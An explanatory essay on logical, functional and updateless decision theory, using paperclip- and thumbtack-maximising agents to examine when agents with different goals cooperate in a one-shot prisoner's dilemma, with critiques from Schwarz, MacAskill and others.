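# Updateless and Logical Decision Theory as a Basis for Cooperation Between Agents with Different Goals

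## The prisoner's dilemma between agents with different goals

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a machine. Standard theories evaluate a single act when the agent chooses. Under logical decision theories, which philosophers and computer scientists have developed mostly since the 2000s, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its own reasoning everywhere the same or similar reasoning takes place. Under updateless decision theories, the agent should also pick a whole plan from the standpoint it had before it observed anything, and then stick to that plan.

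Much of the interest in these theories comes from the surprising way they seem to imply that two agents with quite different goals might each have a reason to help the other, even if they can't talk, bargain or punish each other. The prisoner's dilemma is the place to test this, because the ordinary argument against helping is strongest there.

### Goals and decision procedures

A utility function assigns a number to every way things could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The numbers don't have to measure pleasure or self-interest. Decision theory handles an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence as easily as any other. When an agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it calculates the act's expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. For the paperclip agent, a one-in-four chance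 of 40 paperclips, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 10, the same as 10 paperclips for certain.

An agent's utility function specifies its goals, and its decision procedure determines how it chooses an action given those goals. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat this procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals as inputs and returns an action. Goals and procedure can vary independently, so two agents with entirely different goals could run the same decision procedure, just as a pocket calculator runs the same multiplication routine on different numbers.

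### Paperclips and thumbtacks

Agent A wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else, and agent B wants the same for thumbtacks. They cannot communicate, will never interact again, and must each choose without knowing the other's choice. Each has ten units of material. From one unit, an agent can make either one item of the kind it wants or three of the kind the other wants, perhaps because A's machinery is better suited to thumbtacks and B's to paperclips. Neither agent cares where the items are, so nothing has to be shipped.

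If both agents make their own favourite item, the result is 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks. If both make the other's, the result is 30 of each. If only B makes the other's item, A ends up with 40 paperclips, 10 it made and 30 from B, while B has no thumbtacks. Making the other's item is called "cooperating", and making one's own is called "defecting".

| | B cooperates (makes paperclips) | B defects (makes thumbtacks) |
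|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates (makes thumbtacks)** | 30 paperclips, 30 thumbtacks | 0 paperclips, 40 thumbtacks |
| **A defects (makes paperclips)** | 40 paperclips, 0 thumbtacks | 10 paperclips, 10 thumbtacks |

If B cooperates, A gets 40 paperclips by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 10 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. In both cases, defecting gives A exactly 10 more paperclips, which is what A's own material would yield. An option strictly dominates another when it does better whatever the other player does, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating for A. The same is true for B. If both defect, each gets 10. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither player can gain by changing its own move while the other's stays the same.

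But both players would be better off with 30 each than with 10 each, so the move from 10 to 30 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player has a dominant option, yet both like the result of choosing it less than mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a version in which Bill and Rose each own a cap and would each rather have the other's. Suppose each player values their own cap at V and the other's at k times V, with k greater than 1. If they swap, each gets kV, and if both keep their caps, each gets V. If only one keeps their cap, that player gets V + kV and the other gets nothing. With V = 10 and k = 3, the payoffs are the same as those of A and B.

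The dilemma does not depend on an exchange rate between paperclips and thumbtacks, because A ranks outcomes by paperclips and B ranks them by thumbtacks. Partial cooperation does not avoid it either. For each unit that A gives over to thumbtacks, A loses one paperclip and B gains three thumbtacks, so the same dilemma arises for every unit. Nor can both players do better than mutual cooperation by flipping private coins, as they can in some prisoner's dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a condition that rules this out for symmetric games: the reward for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of the best and worst payoffs. This game meets the condition, since the reward is 30 and the average is 20.

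### Why alien goals make it harder

The mathematician Albert Tucker told the classic story of the prisoner's dilemma to an audience of psychologists in the early 1950s. In it, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Most people who hear the story look for a way to get both suspects to stay silent.

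Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this reaction shows people cannot really imagine caring nothing about an accomplice. They bring in sympathy, honour and a sense of fairness, and for someone who has those feelings, betraying a loyal partner may be worse than mutual loyalty, whatever the prison terms. A player with that preference isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players have it, the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium and each player only needs assurance that the other will cooperate. A game theorist can fairly reply that the payoffs were always supposed to include such feelings, but the story of the prisoners makes it very hard to picture a case where payoffs that include them match the table.

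Yudkowsky proposed a "true prisoner's dilemma" in which four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. Humanity can get the substance only by working with a machine from another dimension, which wants to make it into paperclips. The machine cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe, and feels neither pleasure at success nor hurt at betrayal. The two sides interact only once. If both cooperate, two billion of the sick live and the machine gains two paperclips. If both defect, one billion live and the machine gains one. If only the humans defect, three billion live and the machine gains none. If only the machine defects, none of the sick live and it gains three paperclips.

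Hardly anyone feels inclined to cooperate here, because giving up a billion lives so that a machine can have two paperclips looks monstrous. Yet the structure hasn't changed, and both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, since it saves a billion more lives and produces one more paperclip.

A and B are in this position. They don't care about each other, have no reputations to protect, and share no goal. Two human prisoners would have at least some reason to expect that they will think alike, because they have similar brains and upbringings, but A and B lack this reason. A knows that B wants something A finds worthless, and may wonder how else B is different. Any reason A has to make thumbtacks must be in terms of paperclips.

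### Newcomb's problem

The argument for defecting treats B's choice as fixed, and whether A should treat it that way is the main dispute in modern decision theory. The argument relies on dominance, which works only if the states of the world are independent of the act. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, and that she therefore shouldn't study. This has the form of a dominance argument, but it is wrong because passing depends on studying. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this example to separate two theories, which differ over what kind of independence dominance requires.

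The relevant independence between act and state is causal in causal decision theory (CDT) and probabilistic in evidential decision theory (EDT). A CDT agent holds fixed whatever its act cannot influence and chooses the act with the best expected effects. An EDT agent considers how likely each state would be given that it performs the act, and chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. With U for utility and P for probability, EDT scores an act by summing P(state given act) × U(act and state) over the states. For states that the act cannot influence, CDT uses P(state) in place of P(state given act).

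Usually this makes no difference, and studying is the better choice on both. They give different answers in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

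Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the million is either there or it isn't. If p is its probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it takes both whatever p is.

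The case for taking one box rests largely on the track record, since nearly everyone who took one box left a millionaire and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers aren't persuaded by this. The same textbook notes that business-class passengers are richer than those in economy, but flying business class wouldn't make anyone rich. And a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* grants that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, but denies that this makes the act itself rational. This concession narrows the disagreement, because both sides can agree that it pays to be a one-boxer and differ only over whether that makes one-boxing the right choice after the prediction has been made.

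EDT also has a problem case, the "smoking lesion", in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Not smoking would be evidence of good health, so a straightforward EDT agent refrains and gives up a pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer.

In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of philosophers favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes, which is the causal answer, and 21% favoured one. Anyone who bases a theory of cooperation on rejecting the causal answer is therefore arguing against most specialists.

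### Playing against a copy

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that the two puzzles are the same. Each prisoner can take a sure thousand, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. For each prisoner, the other's choice takes the place of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. For A, the sure thousand corresponds to the ten paperclips it can make for itself, and the million corresponds to the thirty that B may or may not make.

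The sharpest version pits an agent against an exact copy of itself. In the one that Yudkowsky and Soares give, the twins sit in separate rooms and know that they reason identically. Both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. Under EDT the agent cooperates. Learning that it had cooperated would mean that its twin had too, and a million is better news than a thousand. Under CDT it defects, because nothing it does can reach the other room and defecting adds $1,000 in either case. Two CDT twins therefore leave with $1,000 each, and they can see this coming. (Functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, also has the twins cooperate, by a route different from EDT's.)

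Lewis accepted the causal verdict that each agent should defect, however alike the partners are and however sure they are of deciding alike. The philosopher John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), thought this a mistake. If the copy were replaced with an actor who watches the agent and imitates it, with a small chance of error, the four-cell table would be the same. Defecting would still do better whatever the actor did, but nobody would defect for that reason. Leslie argues that a faithful replica should be treated the same way, since an agent can ensure what its double does without causing it. A causal theorist will answer that the actor responds to the agent and the double does not. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that only causal dependence matters, which is the point in dispute.

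The twins in these stories each want money for themselves, so their interests conflict even though they are copies. In the running example, an exact copy of A would have no conflict with A, because both would want paperclips and neither would care who made them. Because A and B have different goals, they cannot be exact copies and can share at most a decision procedure.

In a 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players can reason their way to cooperation without being copies of one another. If reason alone dictates an answer, he claimed, every rational player will reach it, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. He called players superrational if they know this about one another and take it into account. Such players see that they will all choose alike, ask which common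 choice is better, and cooperate. Hofstadter tested this on twenty friends in a one-shot game in which each would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. At least two of the six had other reasons for cooperating, since one flipped a coin and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

The result is only weak evidence about ideal reasoners, but it is a reason not to assume that clever people are superrational. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the "same reasoning, same answer" argument back to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s, and quotes a more principled objection from Ken Binmore, that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently, and exploit their mistakes. This objection is stronger for A and B, who have different goals,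 than for Hofstadter's friends, who all played for dollars. "Make thumbtacks" is cooperation if A concludes it and defection if B does, so any reasoning they share would have to reach a more abstract conclusion, such as "make what the other agent wants", and each would need grounds for believing that the other reasons in those terms.

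## How logical decision theory chooses, and why it cooperates with a copy

Hofstadter's superrational players cooperate because each knows that they will all reach the same answer. His argument doesn't show how an agent can calculate what to do when it faces an imperfect copy, a predictor, or something that doesn't reason at all. Logical decision theories give a rule for calculating expected utility in all these cases. An agent that follows the rule cooperates with a copy of itself and takes advantage of anyone whose choice doesn't depend on its own.

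### From timeless to functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out an early version of logical decision theory, called timeless decision theory (TDT), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs, including in simulations.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows the exact physical state of each but hasn't worked out the product. On the standard theory of causal graphs, someone who knows everything that feeds into two separate events can't learn about one by looking at the other. Yet once the Mars calculator shows 56,088, the observer can be confident that the Venus calculator does too, before any light could travel between them. This is because both displays depend on the product,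 which the observer didn't know. Yudkowsky therefore added a node to the graph for the unknown result of the computation, with an arrow to each calculator. An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, so he gave it the same kind of node.

He admitted that parts were missing, such as a method for drawing the graph when one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly. He also thought that updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed the same year, might have solved a problem that TDT left open. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) continued both lines of work, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) gave the theory its present form and name, functional decision theory (FDT). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) then presented FDT in an academic philosophy journal.

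"Logical decision theory" is the name for the whole family. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes its members as all choosing whichever output of the algorithm now running would give the best outcome. FDT and UDT are hard to tell apart, partly because nobody has fully formalised either. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) concludes that the two seem to rely on the same notion of dependence. UDT puts more emphasis on choosing a whole policy in advance, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies.

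### Surgery on the function

FDT uses a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. In one of Pearl's examples, which Arbital uses, the season affects both the chance of rain and the chance that a sprinkler is on, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the pavement wet. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, while someone who switches it on by hand doesn't, but can still expect wet pavement. Pearl represents switching it on, written do(sprinkler = on), by cutting the arrows that lead into the sprinkler's node in a causal graph, setting the node's value, and recalculating only what lies downstream.

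A CDT agent performs the surgery on its own physical act. It picks the action a with the highest value of

E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x].

Here x is what the agent has observed, V is the utility of the outcome, and E[...] is the expected value under the agent's model of the world. An FDT agent picks the action a with the highest value of

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

P stands for the probabilities in the agent's model, and G for the graph of what depends on what. If we count the graph as part of the model, we can shorten the expression in the inner brackets to FDT(P, x). This expression refers to the decision function's output given this model and these observations, which is the output the agent is computing. The agent can refer to the output before knowing what it is, just as anyone can write down "123 times 456" before working out the answer, so the definition isn't circular.

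The difference matters when an agent plays against a copy. Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In the CDT agent's graph, an arrow runs from the players' shared code to each player's act. The surgery cuts the arrow to the agent's own act but keeps the arrow to the copy's act, so the copy cooperates with some fixed probability p whatever the agent does. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has one of 2p + 1, so the agent defects.

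In the FDT agent's graph, the output of the decision function is a node with arrows to both players' acts, and the agent performs the surgery at that node. If it sets the node to "cooperate", both players cooperate and it gets 2, whereas if it sets the node to "defect", both defect and it gets 1, so it chooses to cooperate. It never considers a case where it defects and its copy doesn't, because in its model the function's output determines both acts. No signal passes between the players, and the agent doesn't believe that one does.

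The copy needn't be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time because it runs nearly the same procedure, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Newcomb's problem works the same way, since an accurate predictor uses something like a copy of the agent to make its prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the FDT agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Even if the agent is almost sure that it will take one box, and therefore that the million is there, it still doesn't prefer to take both, because it evaluates that option by supposing that its function has a different output, which changes the prediction too.

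An EDT agent would make the same choices in these cases, but for a different reason. EDT counts every correlation between the act and the world, while FDT counts only what depends on the decision function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Likewise, an FDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion case because the lesion doesn't depend on its decision function.

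Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is a muddled example, and a letter about termites makes the point better. A homeowner has heard a rumour of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter saying that she writes only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that there are no termites, so an EDT owner pays. An FDT owner keeps the money, because its decision affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. Anyone able to predict the EDT owner could collect $1,000 this way whenever the house had no termites.

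### Cooperation only where it pays

The FDT formula does not reward cooperation for its own sake. The other player's choice matters only through V, the agent's own utility, and only if that choice depends on the agent's. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) gives several cases to correct some readers who expected LDT agents to be friendly to each other. These readers even hoped that a paperclip-maximising AI would leave humanity a few stars for that reason.

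If an entity called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever it expects the agent to do, and offers both, the LDT agent takes both. It leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor there responds to what the agent will do. That predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. If it is right with probability q, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000(1 − q) + $1,000, so taking one box is better whenever q is above 0.5005.

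Soares's next opponent is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock's move is the same whatever the agent does, so the LDT agent defects. In the paperclip and thumbtack game, agent A would defect against such an opponent to get 40 paperclips instead of 30. An unconditional cooperator gets nothing in return from an LDT agent unless the agent cares about what the cooperator wants.

Soares allows one exception. Suppose an agent expects 10% of the players it might meet to be cooperate-rocks, and the other 90% to cooperate only with agents that cooperate both with them and with rocks. Then the LDT agent cooperates with the rock too. With the paperclip payoffs, cooperating with everyone brings A 30 paperclips on average. If A's rule is to defect against rocks, it gets 40 from each rock but only 10 from everyone else, since the others defect and A's best response is to do the same.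 Its average is then 13. On these payoffs, cooperating with rocks is the better policy as long as they make up less than two-thirds of the players. The agent still has no regard for rocks, but it considers all the opponents it might have met, not just the one it faces, and most of them would defect if it defected against rocks.

### Whether winning shows that a choice is rational

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that, in fair problems, FDT agents get at least as much utility as agents who follow rival theories. A problem is fair, roughly, if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, and not on which theory the agent used to decide. Because they judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get, they conclude that FDT gives the rational choice.

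The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He doubts that there is a neutral way to measure a decision theory's success. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it, will leave the $1,000 in the first. FDT agents leave the $1,000, and nearly all of them get the million, while CDT agents usually find the second box empty. But anyone who sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. FDT agents tend to face better problems, though CDT agents do better when both face the same one. Schwarz thinks comparing agents who face the same problem is closer to what a theory of rational choice is about, but he admits that he can't prove it to someone who disagrees.

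*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a harsher example of the objection. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. An FDT agent takes Left, because if its decision function had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there, and the agent would lose nothing. MacAskill proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of its situation and of what each option will bring should take the option that brings the most. FDT violates this principle because the agent can see the bomb and still takes Left.

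Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless theories, replied in a comment on MacAskill's post that the problem description already includes the odds. Before the predictor acts, a plan to take Left saves $100 at a risk of one in a trillion trillion, and people accept that much risk all the time for less. Someone who accepted that gamble and then finds the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and complains that the bet was irrational. The analogy holds only in part, because the agent who finds the bomb, unlike the gambler, can still back out.

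MacAskill applies causal decision theory's familiar distinction between a good disposition and a right act to the prisoner's dilemma. Someone may want to be a person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell, and defecting can still be the right act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes a similar compromise from the FDT side. It treats FDT as a theory of which commitments an agent would have been glad to make beforehand, and leaves the word "rational" for what CDT or EDT recommends.

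Neither proposal gets an agent to cooperate with a copy that already exists. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent that could rewrite one copy's code after the copying would make that copy defect. A commitment made before the copying would cause both copies to cooperate, but two agents with separate origins have no earlier point at which one commitment would do this. The commitment proposal includes the caveat that an agent facing a similar but not identical agent still needs a theory of how their choices are connected.

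The bomb case is an objection to ignoring what one has observed, but agents in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy haven't observed anything that could settle the matter. MacDermott and colleagues' classification separates the two ideas. A version of FDT that updates on its observations takes both transparent boxes but still cooperates with its twin. An updateless version of CDT leaves the thousand behind in the transparent case and defects against its twin. So a reader who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can still think that copies should cooperate.

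The claim that FDT agents always do best in fair problems is harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no precise definition of "fair", and Schwarz describes a case where the vagueness matters. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", he would probably not exist, and he values existing even miserably, so under FDT he has children. A CDT agent in his position has a better life. Excluding the case as unfair because the outcome depends on what somebody else did would also exclude the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. FDT's defenders would have to count the people who never come to exist, and Schwarz would say that this measures success by their own standard.

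A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post described a case in which TDT does worse than CDT. Someone chooses a program to enter in a prisoner's dilemma against TDT agents, each of which thinks its opponent is equally likely to run TDT or CDT. Both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. The TDT agents expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. Anyone who enters a CDT program then gets 6, compared with 5 for a TDT program. Yudkowsky replied that this was outside the class of problems he had designed TDT for, and that the TDT agents might refuse to cooperate if the field included CDT entrants. Either way, following a logical decision theory doesn't guarantee the best result when others can benefit from being mistaken for someone who follows it.

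CDT also faces objections. Suppose Death has perfectly predicted whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. For $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin, which would give it an even chance of escaping. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent turns the coin down because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice, and so acts as if it already had at least an even chance of escaping. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists don't accept that CDT goes wrong in cases like this.

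### Supposing that a function had a different output

Schwarz's second complaint is that the surgery requires the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If the decision function outputs "cooperate" for some input, that is a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. To work out what would happen if it defected, the agent has to suppose that the function outputs "defect" for that same input. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and the usual term in this field is "logical counterfactual".

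Mathematicians reason from false assumptions in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows from the assumption, and everything follows from a falsehood. Both "If my function's output were 'defect', my copy would defect" and "If my function's output were 'defect', my copy would cooperate" are then true. Schwarz adds that if the agent tries to accept only some of the consequences and stays certain of basic arithmetic, its probabilities become incoherent, because that arithmetic contradicts what it is supposing. He also asks how much else should change when the agent supposes a different output for one problem. Its decision function covers every problem it could face, and it isn't clear whether it may hold its outputs for the others fixed.

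MacAskill thinks the natural reading of the supposition has absurd consequences. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the nearest world in which a simple sum has a different answer might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of an account of such reasoning as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they regard it as a technical difficulty. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial must be impossible. An agent that hasn't decided is in a similar position, because it doesn't know which of the outputs it is considering are impossible. It also needs only to answer questions such as how a prediction would change if its decision were different, which people seem to manage without a general method for reasoning about impossible worlds.

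Both the FDT and CDT formulas take the graph as given, but Pearl showed how to discover causal structure through observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical structure. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. Demski replies that CDT will face the same difficulty in the end. He argues that physics is itself mathematics, so supposing that a physical event had gone differently ultimately means supposing that some mathematics had been different. In his view, even EDT has to handle agents that can know their own actions by logic alone. He grants that the problem would look damning if some other theory could avoid it, and that the best current method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements gives something closer to EDT than to FDT.

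Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose it is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, which is not impossible. But this supposition is ambiguous. In the version of the twin dilemma that MacDermott and colleagues use, both agents get their policies by compiling the same source code. The supposition could mean that only the agent's own compilation has a different result, which leaves the twin unchanged, or that the code compiles differently everywhere, which changes the twin too. It supports cooperation only on the second reading, and choosing that reading is most of what FDT amounts to.

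MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless form of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only correlations, which an agent can observe, and it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that many philosophers consider badly defined. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), regards this substitution as an admission of defeat, since an agent that relies on correlations will again refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion case. That is a real drawback for anyone who adopted FDT to get both cases right. It hardly matters for cooperation with a copy, because the agent's choice is correlated with its copy's, and the agent cooperates under FDT, EDT and updateless EDT.

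### When two processes compute the same function

FDT also needs a fact about which things in the world are computing the agent's function, and MacAskill argues that there is no such fact. His example is a foreign calculator that is exactly like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one wouldn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it means "positive", they compute the same one. The devices are physically the same in either case, so the answer depends on how people read their displays. If the same is true of an agent and its predictor, then whether to take one box depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. The problem is worse on a loose enough account of computation, because some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's function step for step. When considering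 a different choice, the agent would then have to suppose that this part of the economy changes too.

A reader of the 2026 critique answers with the philosopher David Chalmers's account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. On that account, the system's internal causal organisation determines which computation it performs, and the two calculators perform the same one with different labels. Demski argues more generally that anyone who thinks a mind is a kind of computation already needs facts about which computations physical systems perform, for instance to say whether a creature is suffering. He agrees that a satisfactory account mustn't bring in the American economy, and that nobody has one yet.

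Even with such an account, most predictors don't run anything like the agent's function. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An FDT agent would presumably treat that as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. A small change in how the predictor works could also suddenly reverse the right answer. Demski accepts that taking both boxes may be correct against such a crude predictor. He also notes that every decision theory has some sudden reversals. A tiny change in the odds can change which option has the highest expected utility, and under CDT, so can a tiny change in what causes what.

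Exact copies pose little difficulty, since two machines with the same code and the same inputs compute the same function on any reasonable account. Agents A and B have different inputs because A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks. When Yudkowsky and Soares apply their formula to the smoking lesion, they suppose that the lesion changes what the agent wants, and they give the function a separate node for each set of wants. When the agent supposes a different output at one node, the other doesn't change. A and B would also have separate nodes, even if they ran identical decision procedures. The FDT formula therefore gives A a reason to make thumbtacks only if A's graph also connects those two nodes.

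## When agents with different goals reason alike enough to cooperate

A can connect the two nodes by describing its decision without mentioning paperclips or thumbtacks. B can arrive at the same description from its side of the game.

### One question for both agents

We can describe A's situation without naming the products. Two agents each have ten units of material. From one unit, an agent can make either one item that it values or three that the other agent values, and it must choose without knowing what the other has chosen. The same description fits B. Suppose both agents apply the same reasoning to this description, which returns either "make your own item" or "make the other's item", and each then works out which product that means.

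If the reasoning returns "make the other's item", A makes thumbtacks, B makes paperclips, and A ends up with 30 paperclips. If it returns "make your own item", A ends up with 10. A therefore prefers the first answer solely because it yields more paperclips. B prefers it too, because it yields 30 thumbtacks instead of 10. Each agent uses its goal to rank the results and to work out which product the answer refers to, but both are comparing 30 with 10 of the item they value. In FDT's terms, A's graph now has a node for the general question, with arrows to both agents' choices, and A performs the surgery on that node.

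Both agents have to gain from the common answer. If B's machine could make only half a paperclip from each unit of material, cooperation would bring A 5 paperclips instead of 10, and A would want the shared reasoning to return "make your own item".

### "Rational" does not mean "identical"

The weak point is the assumption that both agents use the same reasoning. The online essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defends it much as Hofstadter did, arguing that if one choice is better than the other, every rational agent will make that choice, whatever process it uses to get there. A reader replied that rationality limits an agent's choices but doesn't fully determine them, let alone the process behind them. Two rational agents can have different goals and run very different algorithms, and then A would be wrong to think "if I cooperate, B will too".

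As a test, the reader proposed copying the author's rational agent line for line and adding one instruction, to defect against the original. The copy would behave exactly like the original everywhere else and would get the biggest prize in a game between the two, so it is hard to see what makes it irrational. The author had assumed that the players could inspect each other's code, so he answered that the original would notice the extra line and defect too. That may be true, but the cooperation then depends on inspection, and A and B can't inspect each other.

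Different goals make differences in reasoning more likely. An agent that has spent years making paperclips has learned from different problems, and probably from different rivals, than one that makes thumbtacks. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that even agents with the same ideal decision theory may use different decision procedures. They may model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too hard. DiGiovanni writes about bargaining, where the parties disagree over which of several good outcomes to aim for. The paperclip game leaves less room for disagreement, but his point about shortcuts still applies.

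*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect some similarity between agents. They may have a common origin, as when several AI systems run on the same underlying model, or they may independently reach similar solutions to similar tasks. Neither requires a common goal. The paper also makes a more general argument about an ideal reasoner that gives simpler possible worlds a higher prior probability. A world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than a world with two unrelated ones, because much of the same description applies to both. The paper proves that such a reasoner will always treat its own behaviour as carrying some information about its surroundings, including any other agents in them, though this could still be far too little information to act on.

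### How alike is enough

Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability p and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 30p paperclips to A. Defecting is worth 10p + 40(1 − p), or 40 − 30p. Cooperating is better when 30p > 40 − 30p, which is true when p is above 2/3.

Agents can also be alike in that B tends to change its mind when A does. Suppose both initially intend to defect. If A switches to cooperating, B does the same with probability b and otherwise still defects. A expects 30b from switching and 10 from staying, so it should switch if b is above 1/3. The threshold is the same if both initially intend to cooperate. A then expects 10b + 40(1 − b) from switching to defecting, which is less than the 30 from staying whenever b is above 1/3.

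The thresholds set the same condition on B's behavior, though they look very different. A loses 10 paperclips by cooperating, whatever B does, and gains 30 if B cooperates, whatever A does. Cooperating is therefore better for A only if B's probability of cooperating is higher when A cooperates than when A defects, by more than 10/30.

| How B's choice relates to A's | Chance B cooperates if A cooperates | Chance B cooperates if A defects | Difference |
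|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's with probability p, otherwise opposite | p | 1 − p | 2p − 1 |
| Follows A with probability b, otherwise defects | b | 0 | b |
| Follows A with probability b, otherwise cooperates | 1 | 1 − b | b |

When p is 2/3, the difference is 1/3. The two numbers differ because p includes agreement by luck. Two agents tossing separate coins agree half the time, so a p of 1/2 means no dependence and corresponds to a b of 0. A p of 0.6 corresponds to a b of only 0.2, which is too little for A to cooperate.

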